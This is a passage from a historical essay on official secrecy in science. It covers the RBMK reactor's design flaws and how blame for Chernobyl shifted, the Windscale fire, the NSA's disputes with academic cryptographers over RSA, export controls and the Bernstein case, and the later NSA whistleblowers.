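American intelligence had known of an accident for years. *C.I.A. accused of hiding news of Soviet N-disaster* (The Press, 1977) reported the charge that the agency had covered it up. Critics suspected that the agency wanted to protect the American nuclear industry, which is possible, but intelligence agencies also have ordinary reasons to hide what they know about a rival's weapons plants. In 1980 three scientists at Oak Ridge concluded, mainly from the Soviet ecology papers, that there had been an accident. Medvedev cites their analysis in a later article. Moscow admitted the accident in June 1989, almost 32 years after the explosion.

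### How the RBMK could run out of control

In the 1960s the ministry's engineers designed a large power reactor called the RBMK. Uranium fuel sat in about 1,700 tubes running through a stack of graphite blocks, and water flowed up the tubes and boiled into steam for the turbines. The graphite slowed the neutrons, as in the wartime reactors. The water carried away heat and absorbed some neutrons.

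When more of the water turned into steam, it absorbed fewer neutrons, but the graphite kept slowing them. The chain reaction sped up, which produced more heat and more steam. Engineers call this a positive void effect, because steam bubbles are "voids" in the water. In most Western power reactors the water itself slows the neutrons, so losing it weakens the chain reaction.

*The Chernobyl Accident* (INSAG-7), a 1992 report by the IAEA's International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, gives the size of the effect. Reactivity is a measure of how strongly a chain reaction tends to grow. Engineers compare it with β, the share of neutrons that emerge with a delay, often of several seconds. These delayed neutrons are well under 1 percent of the total, but they make a reactor controllable. If reactivity exceeds β, the chain reaction can grow without them, and power can multiply in less than a second.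 In an RBMK with fresh fuel, replacing all the water with steam lowered reactivity by about 2β. After the reactor had run for some time, the same change raised reactivity by 4β to 5β. The designers had calculated that a reactor losing its water would gain at most 2β and then shut itself down.

The control rods had a separate flaw. They absorbed neutrons, so lowering them should have slowed the reaction. But a length of graphite hung below each rod to keep water from filling the channel when operators raised the rod. With the rod fully raised, the graphite sat in the middle of the seven-meter core, with 1.25 meters of water above and below it. Full insertion took 18 seconds. As the rod came down, the graphite pushed out the water at the bottom of the core. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the reaction there could speed up before the absorbing part of the rod arrived.

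This mattered most when nearly all the rods were fully raised. According to a 1991 Soviet commission report that the IAEA reprinted, an emergency shutdown worked well with the equivalent of about 30 rods in the core. With only 7, inserting the rods added reactivity for the first eight seconds. The operating rules set a minimum of 15.

### Warnings from Leningrad, Moscow and Ignalina

The first RBMK, near Leningrad, had a serious accident on the night of November 30, 1975. Yusov, Sheretyuk and Karpukhina (2024), in *The Leningrad nuclear power plant Accident (1975)*, reconstruct it mostly from memoirs. The night shift was taking one of two turbines out of service when an operator switched off the wrong one, and the reactor shut down automatically. Xenon, a waste product that absorbs neutrons, then built up in the core. The safe course was to wait about a day for it to decay.

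Instead the shift tried to restore power quickly, partly to keep its bonus, and withdrew almost all the control rods. Only one part of the core restarted. That part overheated and a fuel tube burst, and staff later had to remove nearly a hundred damaged or leaking fuel assemblies. Estimates of the release range from 137,000 to 1.5 million curies. Nobody told the nearby town about it. Viktor Abakumov, an engineer on the shift, later argued that his colleague's skill at the controls had caused the accident, because most operators could not have restarted the reactor in that state.

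The plant belonged to Medium Machine Building, while the Energy Ministry was to run the RBMKs then under construction at Chernobyl and Kursk. Medium Machine Building investigated the accident itself and kept the findings from Energy Ministry staff. A trainee from Chernobyl went to the control room the next day, but the director had forbidden staff to share such information with Energy Ministry employees. The official cause was a manufacturing defect in the tube.

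The ministry's own specialists knew about the danger from steam in the core. A commission discussed it in 1976, and the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow, the reactor's scientific supervisor, called for an additional, faster shutdown system. The ministry made some changes, including more control rods and the 15-rod minimum, but did not install the faster system. Viktor Bryukhanov, Chernobyl's director, told the Politburo in July 1986 that he and his colleagues had never heard about the Leningrad accident, according to the National Security Archive's *Session of the Politburo of the CC CPSU* (1986).

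Some scientists at the Kurchatov Institute had objected before the Leningrad reactor started up in 1973. The historian David Marples, quoted in Russian Life (2016), wrote that critics reportedly found more than thirty design flaws and that at least one official lost his job for pointing them out. Accounts of Chernobyl often mention V. P. Volkov, a specialist at the institute who reportedly sent memos about the void effect and the control rods to his superiors, including the director, Anatoly Aleksandrov. The memos are hard to find, so it is difficult to judge how specific they were or whether Aleksandrov took them seriously.

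The clearest warning came in late 1983, when physicists starting up a new reactor at Ignalina, in Lithuania, measured the surge from the control rods. The same effect appeared that winter during the startup of Chernobyl's Unit 4, the reactor that later exploded. According to Forgotten Chernobyl, operators at Ignalina described the effect in a letter on February 2, 1984, to authorities in Moscow, to the Kurchatov Institute and to several plants, including Chernobyl.

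This time the information passed between the ministries. The Kurchatov Institute called the effect extremely dangerous and predicted that more analysis would reveal other hazardous situations. The chief designer told the RBMK plants that he would limit how many rods operators could fully withdraw and that he would change the design. Neither happened. INSAG-7 found that many people had apparently assumed the dangerous conditions would never arise, and that the matter was then forgotten. The plants never changed their instructions, so the people in Chernobyl's control room did not learn of the danger, even though a letter had gone to their plant.

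Other warnings reached senior officials, but fixing the problems they described would not have fixed the control rods. The Wilson Center Digital Archive lists a February 1979 KGB report to the party's Central Committee on poor construction at Chernobyl. In May 1983 a KGB officer, Samoylov (1983), ranked Leningrad, Kursk and Chernobyl as the most dangerous plants because it was practically impossible to build a protective shell around an RBMK. In the spring of 1986 the journalist Lyubov Kovalevska criticized Chernobyl's construction in a Ukrainian weekly.

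### How the blame shifted

On the night of April 25, 1986, the staff of Chernobyl's Unit 4 prepared to test whether a slowing turbine could still run the cooling pumps. The reactor's power fell almost to zero, and the staff could raise it only to 200 megawatts of heat instead of the planned 700 or more. They went ahead with nearly all the control rods withdrawn, leaving the equivalent of 6 to 8 in the core. At 1:23 a.m. an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button, and the reactor exploded within seconds.

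At the Politburo session on July 3, Boris Shcherbina, who led the government investigation, called the staff's mistakes the main cause but also reported that the rods could strengthen the void effect as they entered the core. The minister, Yefim Slavsky, who had deceived Sakharov about a bomb test in 1962, insisted that the RBMK was a good reactor. His deputy said it was safe if people followed the rules, and Gorbachev accused him of repeating what the ministry had been saying for 30 years.

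In August a Soviet delegation led by the chemist Valery Legasov explained the accident to foreign experts in Vienna. It blamed an improbable series of violations by the operators and did not mention the flaw in the rods. The international safety group found this explanation plausible and largely adopted it in its first report, INSAG-1. But some Western analysts could not reproduce the power surge from the data they had, so they proposed the rods as another cause. Soviet experts first acknowledged the effect publicly in 1987.

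The fuller correction came from a Soviet commission that reported in 1991. Nikolai Steinberg, a former chief engineer at Chernobyl who had moved to the state nuclear regulator, led it. He told Nuclear Engineering International that the Kurchatov Institute and the reactor's design bureau refused to give him the data recorded at Chernobyl. A senior judge let him copy the evidence from the criminal case, and many of the ministry's own specialists helped him. According to Steinberg, the Kurchatov Institute had concluded by June 1986 that only the control rods and the void effect together could explain the explosion.

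INSAG-7, published in November 1992, withdrew several accusations against the operators. The Soviet experts had said that the rules forbade running the reactor below 700 megawatts, but no such rule existed at the time. They had also criticized the operators for switching off the emergency cooling system, but the chief engineer had authorized this, and it did not affect the accident. Procedures also allowed the staff to disable an automatic shutdown linked to the turbines. The safety group now thought that leaving this shutdown on might only have destroyed the reactor a little earlier.

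The group did not entirely clear the operators, who had run the reactor with too few rods in the core and changed the test on the spot when conditions were not as planned. It called the changes to the test "reprehensible", along with the failure to fix the rods. It was also less certain than Steinberg about what started the power surge. Steinberg says the surge began only after someone pressed the button, while the group called the rods "probably" decisive. Anatoly Dyatlov, who supervised the test and went to prison for the accident, thought even the revised version was wrong in places. In Nuclear Engineering International, he disputed its claim that water had begun boiling at the very bottom of the core.

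### Secrecy, production pressure and poor design

Poor design made the explosion possible, and much of it came from trying to save money. Steinberg explains that the government wanted nuclear power quickly so that it could export more oil and gas. Soviet factories could not make enough of the large steel vessels that another type of reactor needed, but they could easily make parts for the RBMK. The void effect was strong partly because the designers wanted more energy from each load of fuel. In the 1965 draft design, the absorbing part of the rods covered the full seven meters of the core, but in the final version it was five meters long.

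Production pressure also affected how people ran the plants. Shcherbina told the Politburo that staff pay at Chernobyl depended on how much electricity the plant produced. Such pressure probably mattered more in the Leningrad accident, where the operators were rushing to restore power, than in the Chernobyl test, which took place during a planned shutdown.

Secrecy best explains why people at Chernobyl did not learn from the accident at Leningrad. It also protected the designers from outside criticism. Until 1984 the committee that supervised nuclear safety was part of the ministry that designed the reactors. The safety group thought an independent review would surely have found the flaws. But secrecy does not explain why nobody acted on the Ignalina measurements, since the designers, the scientific supervisor and the plants had all heard about them. The engineers also knew what to do, and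 they announced the main safety measures within a month and a half of the explosion. They later installed a shutdown system that worked in 2.5 seconds. Before 1986 they had been unwilling to spend money or lose output to prevent an accident they considered very unlikely.

The operators might still have saved the reactor if they had understood the danger. They believed the 15-rod minimum was meant to spread power evenly across the core, not to make an emergency shutdown work. Bryukhanov told the Politburo that he had not known the reason for the limit, and that everyone had trusted the shutdown button. Feynman had warned the Army at Oak Ridge against giving people safety rules without explaining them.

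### Did Britain do better at Windscale?

On October 10, 1957, eleven days after the Mayak explosion, workers at Windscale in northwest England discovered a fire in a reactor that made plutonium for British bombs. The reactor's graphite stored energy as neutrons struck it, and the staff had been heating the graphite to release that energy safely. Part of the core overheated and burned until workers flooded it with water the next day. The managers had accepted smaller safety margins because they were under pressure to produce tritium, a form of hydrogen, for Britain's hydrogen bomb program.

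Windscale's builders had heeded one warning, from John Cockcroft, the physicist who had backed Szilard's secrecy plan in 1939. He insisted during construction on filters at the top of the chimneys. Others thought the filters a waste of money, but they caught much of the radioactive dust from the fire. About 20,000 curies of radioactive iodine still escaped. Within days the government banned the sale of milk from an area that grew to about 200 square miles, and newspapers reported the ban. People around Mayak received no such public explanation, although far more radioactive material had fallen on them.

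The government was much less open about the causes. The physicist William Penney led an inquiry that found serious faults in the plant's organization, instruments and instructions. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan was trying to persuade the United States to share nuclear secrets with Britain again, and feared the report would damage confidence in British competence. He kept it secret and published a shorter account that put more emphasis on staff mistakes, much as the Soviet delegation did in Vienna 29 years later.

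The comparison is imperfect, because the Windscale accident was smaller and also happened in a secret weapons program. Still, it suggests an open society does better at warning the people in immediate danger, since a government can hardly ban milk without telling farmers and shops. Openness did much less to reveal what the managers had done wrong. Britain released Penney's full report in January 1988, only about a year and a half before Moscow admitted the Mayak explosion.

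## The NSA and academic mathematicians, 1958 to 1999

The NSA had secrets that were harder to guard than the design of a nuclear weapon. A country that learns how the weapon works still needs uranium, factories and thousands of workers to build one, but a mathematician can invent a code with pencil and paper. By the 1970s, people who had never worked for the agency were inventing codes and publishing the results.

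### A half-time bargain in Princeton

In the late 1950s the NSA asked the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a nonprofit overseen by a group of universities, to set up a division where mathematicians would work on the agency's problems. IDA's *Wayne Raskind, Begins role as Director of CCR-P* dates the founding to 1959. The next year Princeton University built von Neumann Hall to house the division. Princeton Alumni Weekly calls the division a Sputnik-era successor to Bletchley Park. Poleg writes in *The Simons Defense* that IDA let the government hire top talent without the constraints of civil-service salaries and bureaucracy.

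The division's researchers could spend half their time on their own work. Jim Simons, a geometer who joined in 1964 at 26, spent half his time devising algorithms for attacking codes and the other half studying surfaces that, like soap films, have the smallest possible area, along with their equivalents in higher dimensions. According to the Simons Foundation's *Science Lives*, this research won him a major geometry prize in 1976. Lipton (2024) recalls in *Just Jim* that the computer scientist Donald Knuth and the logician J. Barkley Rosser also consulted for the division.

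This arrangement generously compensated mathematicians for the credit they lost by doing secret work. Jack Good had to disguise his wartime statistics before he could publish them. Simons could not publish his work on codes, but he could earn an ordinary academic reputation in an unrelated subject.

The division was less accommodating about politics. Maxwell Taylor, a retired general who became IDA's president in 1966, defended the Vietnam War in a *New York Times* article. Simons replied in a 1967 letter to the newspaper that the country should invest its talent and money at home instead. He later told a *Newsweek* reporter that he would stop doing Defense Department work until the war ended. IDA dismissed him in 1968, according to the Simons Foundation's *Remembering the Life and Careers of Jim Simons*.

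Poleg says that Simons lost his job because of the letter. The remark to *Newsweek* probably mattered more, because few employers would keep someone who publicly refused to do half his work. Simons objected to a war, not to code-breaking, and losing the job did his career little harm. Stony Brook University soon hired him to run its mathematics department, and he later made a fortune with a hedge fund. A mathematician without his reputation would have had more reason to keep quiet.

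Student protesters also singled out the Princeton division, according to INFORMS's *Institute for Defense Analyses*. Twelve universities oversaw IDA by then, and the protests led them to give up that role in 1968. The code-breaking continued, and IDA notes that its mission did not change.

### Why factoring became sensitive

In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the idea of public-key cryptography, which GCHQ had discovered earlier and kept secret. Diffie and Hellman did not yet have a practical way to encrypt a message with a public key. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) announced one in April 1977, which became known as RSA, after their initials.

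RSA resembles Clifford Cocks's secret method, but the receiver also chooses an exponent. Suppose she keeps the primes 3 and 11 to herself and publishes their product, 33, with an exponent of 3. To send her the number 4, the sender cubes it to get 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31.

To undo this, she subtracts 1 from each prime and multiplies the results, which gives 2 × 10 = 20. She then looks for a number that leaves a remainder of 1 when she multiplies it by the public exponent and divides by 20. The answer is 7, because 3 × 7 = 21. She raises 31 to the seventh power, divides by 33, and the remainder is the original message:

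$$4^3 = 64 \equiv 31 \pmod{33}, \qquad 31^7 = 27{,}512{,}614{,}111 \equiv 4 \pmod{33}$$

The sign ≡ means that two numbers leave the same remainder when divided by 33. An eavesdropper knows 33, 3 and 31 but needs the number 20, and the standard way to find it is to split 33 into its prime factors, which is easy for a number this small. RSA depends on factoring large numbers being much harder than checking whether a large number is prime. Landau explains in *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency* that, with the methods of the early 1980s, a computer could check whether a fifty-digit number was prime in about fifteen seconds, but nobody could realistically factor the product of two fifty-digit primes.

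Nobody had proved that factoring was hard, so a number theorist might find a fast method at any time, and anyone who had it could read messages encrypted with RSA. Mathematicians had studied factoring for centuries without asking whether their work endangered anyone. Landau now wondered whether the NSA would try to suppress factoring research.

Both discoveries alarmed the NSA. An internal history, quoted by Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), records that the agency regarded the Diffie-Hellman technique as classified, although it accepted that Diffie and Hellman had worked without any secret material. The history also includes a complaint that the agency had reviewed the application for a grant that funded some of Rivest's work and let it through, because the wording "was so general that the Agency did not spot the threat."

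### Claims of authority that nobody could find

Rivest's grant came from the National Science Foundation (NSF), a civilian agency that funds much of the country's basic research. In June 1975, a researcher who worked with both the NSF and the NSA told Fred Weingarten, an NSF official, that only the NSA could legally fund cryptography research. Weingarten held up new grants in the field while he checked. Within a week, the NSF's lawyers had found no such law, and the NSA's lawyers couldn't find one either.

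In April 1977 two NSA officials visited Weingarten at the National Science Foundation and suggested that a presidential directive gave them control over all cryptographic work. When he said he had already looked into that, one of them remarked that they would have to get a law passed. Weingarten agreed to let the NSA comment on proposals, but ruled out secret reviews such as "Don't support this but I can't tell you why." Three weeks later an NSA official thanked the foundation for agreeing to consider the security implications of grants. Weingarten's superior wrote that he had agreed to no such thing. The House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) prints this correspondence and concludes that the NSA tended to exaggerate its authority, though the committee did not try to find out whether this was deliberate.

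That July the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which published Hellman's papers, received a letter from one of its members, Joseph Meyer. He warned that publishing work on cryptography might violate weapons export rules, which also covered encryption devices and technical information about them. Meyer gave only his home address, but reporters from *Science* discovered that he worked for the NSA. A Senate committee later found that he had written on his own initiative.

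The letter still had an effect. On their lawyers' advice, the MIT group stopped mailing copies of the RSA paper for a while. Hellman consulted Stanford's lawyer, explaining that he had already tried to stay out of the NSA's way but that its staff would not tell him which subjects to avoid. He also argued that businesses and private citizens now needed encryption, and that leaving their computers unprotected itself threatened national security.

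The lawyer thought publication was legal. By Hellman's account, the lawyer also told him that Stanford would defend him in court but could not go to jail for him. Two of Hellman's students, Ralph Merkle and Stephen Pohlig, were due to present their work at an IEEE symposium at Cornell on October 10. The lawyer advised them not to, since a long court case would be harder on a student than on a tenured professor. The students still wanted to speak, but changed their minds after talking to their families. They stood on the stage while Hellman presented their papers, and the government took no action.

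### The secrecy order on Davida's invention

The government had a law it could enforce against George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee. In October 1977 a foundation connected with the university applied for a patent on an encryption device he had invented. Six months later the Patent Office sent him a secrecy order at the NSA's request. He could face two years in prison and a $10,000 fine if he told anyone except federal agents how the device worked. The order gave no reason, end date or way to appeal, according to Wallerstein's *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (1982). A group of inventors in Seattle received a similar order for an inexpensive radio voice scrambler.

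After protests and press coverage, the government lifted Davida's order in June 1978 and the order on the voice scrambler that October. Vice Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, who had become the NSA's director on the day Meyer wrote his letter, called the Davida order a bureaucratic error. Middle managers had requested it without realizing that the material had already been published. But Inman had personally approved the scrambler order, because his reviewers had disagreed about it and he thought the agency should favor national security in cases of doubt.

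Inman also said that if Davida had published his idea in a journal, there would have been no question of a secrecy order. He was right. The law suited the agency's purpose badly because it could be used to silence an inventor who wanted to earn money from an idea, but not a professor who published the same idea.

The arms-export rules might have closed that gap, but the Justice Department doubted that they could. In May 1978 its lawyers advised the White House that the rules were unconstitutional where they imposed a prior restraint (a ban on speech before it takes place) on private scientists' cryptographic ideas. They thought review before publication might be lawful with precise limits and proper safeguards. The government did not release this opinion, and most researchers still did not know of it when a House subcommittee published it in 1980. Inman disagreed with it and told the subcommittee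 that officials hire lawyers to support positions they have already taken.

### Inman's speech

The NSA had avoided public discussion for a quarter of a century. In October 1978 Inman gave *Science* the first press interview by any NSA director, and in January 1979 he explained the agency's concerns in a speech to military communications specialists.

Inman warned that academics might rediscover methods the NSA was using to read foreign messages, and that foreign governments would then switch to better codes. Academics might also publish the principles behind American coding machines and so help enemies attack those machines. He believed the government had too little power to prevent this. In the interview he had suggested something like the born-secret doctrine for nuclear information.

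But Inman said that any restriction should cover only a small core of critical information, that the government should have to justify it before a judge, and that people who lost money should be compensated. He also acknowledged that outside research could benefit everyone. These were better protections than Davida had received under the secrecy law. Inman had a bill drafted inside the government along these lines, but Congress and the Carter administration wanted less Pentagon control of trade and research, and the bill was "dead on arrival," according to the NSA's history.

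The speech also hurt the agency's credibility in the long run. In it, Inman called it "totally false" that the NSA had weakened the Data Encryption Standard (DES), an encryption method that the government adopted in 1977 for unclassified data and that banks came to use widely. Documents declassified decades later show that the NSA had pressed IBM, which designed DES, to shorten the key from 64 bits to 48. They compromised on 56. Each bit doubles the number of possible keys, so trying every 56-bit key takes 1/256 as much work as trying every 64-bit key.

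Diffie and Hellman had campaigned publicly for a longer key to make DES safer, but they did not change the standard. Some critics also suspected a backdoor, and they seem to have been wrong. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) reports that other changes the NSA suggested appear to have strengthened DES against a kind of attack that few outsiders then knew about. Because the agency would not explain its reasons, critics could not tell the helpful changes from the harmful one.

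### Two grants in 1980

On August 14, 1980, an NSF official telephoned Adleman and told him the foundation would not pay for parts of his research. When Adleman asked why, the official called it an "interagency matter." Inman telephoned the next day and offered to have the NSA fund the work.

Adleman, who had not applied to the NSA, refused. He wondered what would happen if the agency wanted to classify his results and he objected, and he called the arrangement "a very frightening collusion between agencies." Rivest, whose own proposal was also under review, said he was shocked because the work concerned basic questions about which computations are hard.

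Inman told *Science* that he had simply picked two good proposals to start an NSA program of open research grants. The NSF had suggested such a program to him two years earlier. But Wallerstein reports that Inman gave a different reason in his letters to the NSF that summer: publishing the likely results would seriously harm national security. Adleman's suspicion was therefore reasonable, whatever the NSA would have done with his results.

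The foundation reversed its position on funding and approved Adleman's grant in December 1980, but required him to report anything that might need classification and to delay publishing it for up to 60 days while officials decided. MIT objected to this wording for Rivest's grant. It already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to other experts for comment, and saw no need for more. After negotiations, Rivest received his grant in September 1981. A decision at White House level let both agencies continue funding cryptography.

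### Voluntary review and Davida's dissent

Meanwhile, the American Council on Education, which represents universities, had set up a Public Cryptography Study Group to look for a compromise. It first met in March 1980. Its nine members included Davida and the NSA's chief lawyer, as well as mathematicians, computer scientists and university officials.

The members had no security clearances, so the NSA could not show them evidence for its fears. Its lawyer suggested that they provisionally accept on faith that published research might sometimes endanger national security. The group voted seven to one to consider a system of restraint on that basis. The House committee was uneasy that the members were weighing limits on publication because of threats that nobody could describe to them. It also noted that they had not seen the Justice Department's opinion.

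The study group rejected compulsory review, partly because it could not judge how much secrecy was necessary. In early 1981 it proposed a two-year voluntary trial. The NSA would invite authors to send it their manuscripts when they submitted them to a journal. It would return each one promptly and explain, as far as it could, any changes or delays it wanted. An author who disagreed could appeal to a panel of five people with security clearances, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. The panel could only advise the agency, but authors and journals could ignore the agency's requests.

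Davida wrote a minority report against any restraint. He argued that nobody could separate basic research in cryptography from its applications, since cheap microprocessors could turn a theoretical procedure into a working machine almost immediately. He feared that a voluntary system would lead to a compulsory one, and that the NSA would cite the group's report as evidence that controls were needed. He wrote that the agency should do its job "in the old-fashioned way: stay ahead of others."

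The plan resembled Gregory Breit's wartime committee, which also relied on authors' cooperation. But in 1940 physicists judged one another's papers and all knew what they were afraid of, whereas under this plan the NSA judged the papers and might not be able to give its reasons. An advisory panel to the NSF called the system unnecessary and likely to damage research. The American Mathematical Society agreed to publicize the NSA's requests but not to endorse them.

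In practice the review was mild, and the compulsion Davida feared did not come about. By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers and raised concerns about two, and both cases were resolved to everyone's satisfaction. Landau describes the changes it requested as minor. The National Research Council found in 1996 that the agency had asked for few changes since then and that the review did not seem to have discouraged research in any lasting way.

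The review was the most visible form of influence and perhaps the least important. According to the NSA's history, Inman obtained a commitment that the Office of Naval Research would coordinate its grants with the agency. Researchers often never learn why their proposals were rejected, so nobody can count how many projects this coordination affected.

### The fear of one breakthrough paper

The NSA was not satisfied with the study group's plan. Wallerstein reports that the agency worried most about a "blockbuster" paper, a radical advance that might slip through and do serious damage. It expected the risk to grow as more people entered the field.

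If one paper in a thousand could cause a disaster, the first 46 would probably still have been harmless, so their record does not show that later papers would be safe. The NSA also had unusually little room for error, because governments keep coding equipment for a long time. Some machines still in use in 1982 dated from soon after the Second World War, and the agency was designing others to last until 2030. If a published theorem made this equipment insecure, the agency could not replace it all quickly, and nobody could withdraw the theorem once people had read it.

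But voluntary review was a weak defense against such a paper. The journal's referees received the manuscript at the same time as the NSA, and an author with a famous result had the least reason to agree to a delay. Hellman thought researchers who could not publish would "give 100 talks before they submit it for publication." RSA had also spread informally. After *Scientific American* described it in August 1977, about 7,000 people wrote to MIT for the technical report.

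Even compulsory review would have covered only Americans. Inman testified in 1980 that none of the academics' ideas were new to the government, which had usually examined them years before. He also claimed that the NSA had known of public-key cryptography a decade before Diffie and Hellman, though *NSAM 160* notes that he offered no proof. If American and British agencies could find these ideas in secret, a Soviet agency could too. Suppressing a paper about a weak code would then mainly keep the code's users from learning that they should stop using it. The case for delay is strongest when few people could repeat the discovery and users need time to switch. The question of when delay is justified returned in late 2026, when the NSA moved to restrict AI research on code-breaking.

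### The 1985 directive

The dispute over cryptography was part of a wider argument about whether the Soviet Union was benefiting from American research. A 1982 National Academy of Sciences study concluded that universities and open publication were only a minor source of the technology the Soviets acquired. President Reagan accepted much of this reasoning in September 1985 in directive NSDD-189, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (White House, 1985).

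The directive defined fundamental research as basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. Such research was to remain unrestricted as far as possible. If national security required control of federally funded work at universities and laboratories, the government had to classify it, and agencies were supposed to decide whether to do so before awarding a grant. This ruled out vague conditions on unclassified work, such as requiring researchers to watch for anything sensitive. Physics Today's *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted* welcomed the policy as a milestone that scientists had fought hard for.

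NSDD 189 had a large exception, because it still allowed restrictions "as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes," which included the arms-export law. The directive also covered only federally funded research. It remained in force under later presidents, as Condoleezza Rice (2001) confirmed for the Bush administration in *Condoleezza Rice Letter on NSDD 189*.

### Bernstein and the export rules

In the 1990s the main fight was about exports. The government treated most encryption with keys longer than 40 bits as a munition, and companies needed a license to sell it abroad. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and a DES key has 65,536 times as many.

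The government also tried to keep its access to encrypted telephone calls. In 1993 it proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt calls with a secret NSA method. A copy of the key would be stored where the authorities could obtain it. Almost all the written comments the government received were hostile, but it adopted the chip as a voluntary standard in 1994.

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to post it on the internet. In 1992, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Federal appeals court strikes down encryption policy*, the State Department told him he needed an export license, which he could not get. After Bernstein sued, the department conceded in June 1995 that he was free to publish his paper about Snuffle but not the program's source code, the instructions that programmers write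 and read, according to a later ruling by the U.S. Court of Appeals. He could therefore explain his method in English or mathematics but not in a programming language.

In 1996, Judge Marilyn Hall Patel decided in *Bernstein v. United States Department of State* that source code is speech and that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint. Just before her ruling, President Clinton moved regulation of nonmilitary encryption to the Commerce Department, so Bernstein had to challenge a new set of rules. Patel ruled for him again, and on May 6, 1999, the appeals court agreed with her in an opinion by Judge Betty Fletcher.

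FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy* (1999) warned that the decision might not last, and that September the court withdrew it to rehear the case before a larger panel. But the government announced the same month that it would relax the export rules, and the rehearing never took place. Bernstein had won most of the freedom he wanted without setting a lasting precedent, much as *The Progressive* had with its article on the hydrogen bomb.

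### Why control failed and what the NSA lost

The legal obstacles were serious, but demand for encryption probably mattered more. When Inman became director, he could think of few buyers for it other than governments and drug dealers. He went to California to find out why academics cared about it, and they told him that computers would soon hold information that businesses and individuals needed to protect. They were right, and the harm from leaving information unprotected was already visible. Landau mentions that the Soviet Union used intercepted telephone calls to and from the Department of Agriculture to help it buy record amounts of American grain in 1972 and 1973.

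The growth of the field also undermined the review system. In 1982 only a few dozen researchers worked on cryptography and they published fewer than 100 papers a year, so one agency could read everything. Inman recalled that voluntary review broke down after about a decade because the uses of encryption had multiplied, but the National Research Council wrote in 1996 that the procedure was still in effect. Both accounts may be true if the NSA never formally ended the procedure and most authors stopped taking part.

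The NSA lost its near monopoly on advanced cryptography and could no longer decide what Americans knew about it. It seems to have lost much less intelligence than it feared. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that foreign governments adopted the new methods more slowly than he had expected, so less of their traffic became unreadable. Hellman added that people who use good encryption often make mistakes that an agency can exploit. Neither man could cite figures, and the records that would settle the matter are secret. The NSA also kept its influence over research money, technical standards and, for two decades, exports.

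*NSA's Efforts to Secure Private Sector Telecommunications Infrastructure* (2015) describes how the NSA came to support looser export rules in the late 1990s, after its defensive branch had begun working quietly to improve the security of civilian networks. Inman said that if he faced the decision again, he would want to know how quickly the academics could make strong encryption available. He pointed to the theft of designs for the F-35 fighter jet as an example of the harm weak protection had done. According to Bomgardner's *Non-Secret Encryption*, the agency admitted Diffie to its Hall of Honor in 2020.

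Hellman later questioned how he had decided to publish. He recalls that during the dispute he stopped asking what was right and thought instead about how much influence he could have. He recognized this much later, while watching a documentary in which Manhattan Project scientists explained why they had kept working after Germany's defeat. He thought they had decided what they wanted and then found reasons for it. Hellman thinks he would still have published most of what he did, but he had not thought the decision through carefully enough to know that at the time.

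## Mathematicians and the NSA after internal complaints and the Snowden leaks, 2001 to 2016

In the cryptography dispute of 1977 to 1982, the NSA's main critics worked outside the agency. After 2001, some of its own staff accused it of wasting money and spying on Americans, first through official channels.

### Complaints from inside

William Binney, a mathematician who spent more than thirty years at the NSA, helped build ThinThread, an inexpensive system for finding useful messages in internet traffic. By his account, it kept Americans' identities encrypted until a court approved a search. The agency's director, Michael Hayden, preferred Trailblazer, a much larger program that relied on contractors. Binney and two colleagues, Kirk Wiebe and Edward Loomis, retired in October 2001. Binney later said that the agency had begun using parts of ThinThread on Americans' data without the privacy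 protections.

In September 2002 the three men complained to the Pentagon's inspector general, together with Diane Roark, who had overseen the NSA for the House intelligence committee. Thomas Drake, a senior NSA executive, did not sign the complaint but became an important source for the resulting audit.

The DoD Inspector General's *Requirements for the TRAILBLAZER and THINTHREAD Systems* (2004) lists the allegations that Trailblazer had wasted money and that the NSA had disregarded solutions to urgent national security needs and altered or suppressed studies. Censors blacked out most of the findings in the released audit, but what remains gives the complaint some support. The auditors cite an outside study from July 2001 that called Trailblazer poorly executed. Many interviewees asked not to be named because they feared reprisals from management. The NSA rejected two of the six recommendations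 and only partly accepted the others. Its director replied that the world's most advanced experts had assessed the situation and were confident in what the agency was doing. The NSA abandoned Trailblazer in 2006, after reportedly spending more than $1 billion.

The complaint about waste led to a long audit, but it covered only how the NSA had acquired the two systems. Drake also objected, apparently without effect, to the warrantless surveillance that President George W. Bush had authorized after the September 11, 2001, attacks. Drake said that he raised this with an NSA lawyer, who told him the program was legal and that he should stop asking about it.

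The *New York Times* revealed the warrantless program in December 2005, and the FBI looked for the paper's source. In July 2007 agents searched the homes of Binney, Wiebe, Loomis and Roark. Binney said one agent pointed a gun at him as he came out of the shower. That November they searched Drake's house. The government never charged any of the five with giving the story to the *Times*. But Drake had talked to a *Baltimore Sun* reporter about waste at the agency. He said he had passed on only unclassified information.

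In April 2010 a grand jury indicted Drake on ten felony counts, five of them under the Espionage Act for keeping classified documents at home. He faced up to 35 years in prison. Prosecutors dropped all ten counts in June 2011, days before the trial, after the judge ruled on how much they would have to reveal in court. Drake pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor, exceeding his authorized use of a government computer. The judge gave him a year of probation and community service, and sharply criticized the government for waiting more than two years between the search and the indictment. By then Drake had lost his career and was working in an Apple store.

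John Crane, a former senior official in the inspector general's office, alleged in 2016 that colleagues there who were responsible for protecting Drake had revealed his role to the Justice Department and destroyed documents that could have helped his defense. Whether or not Crane was right, other NSA employees could see what had happened to people who used the official channels.

### Snowden and the official channels

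In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a computer specialist who worked for NSA contractors, gave journalists a large collection of secret documents. Among other things, they showed that the agency was collecting records of nearly all Americans' telephone calls. Snowden later said that Drake's example had influenced him.

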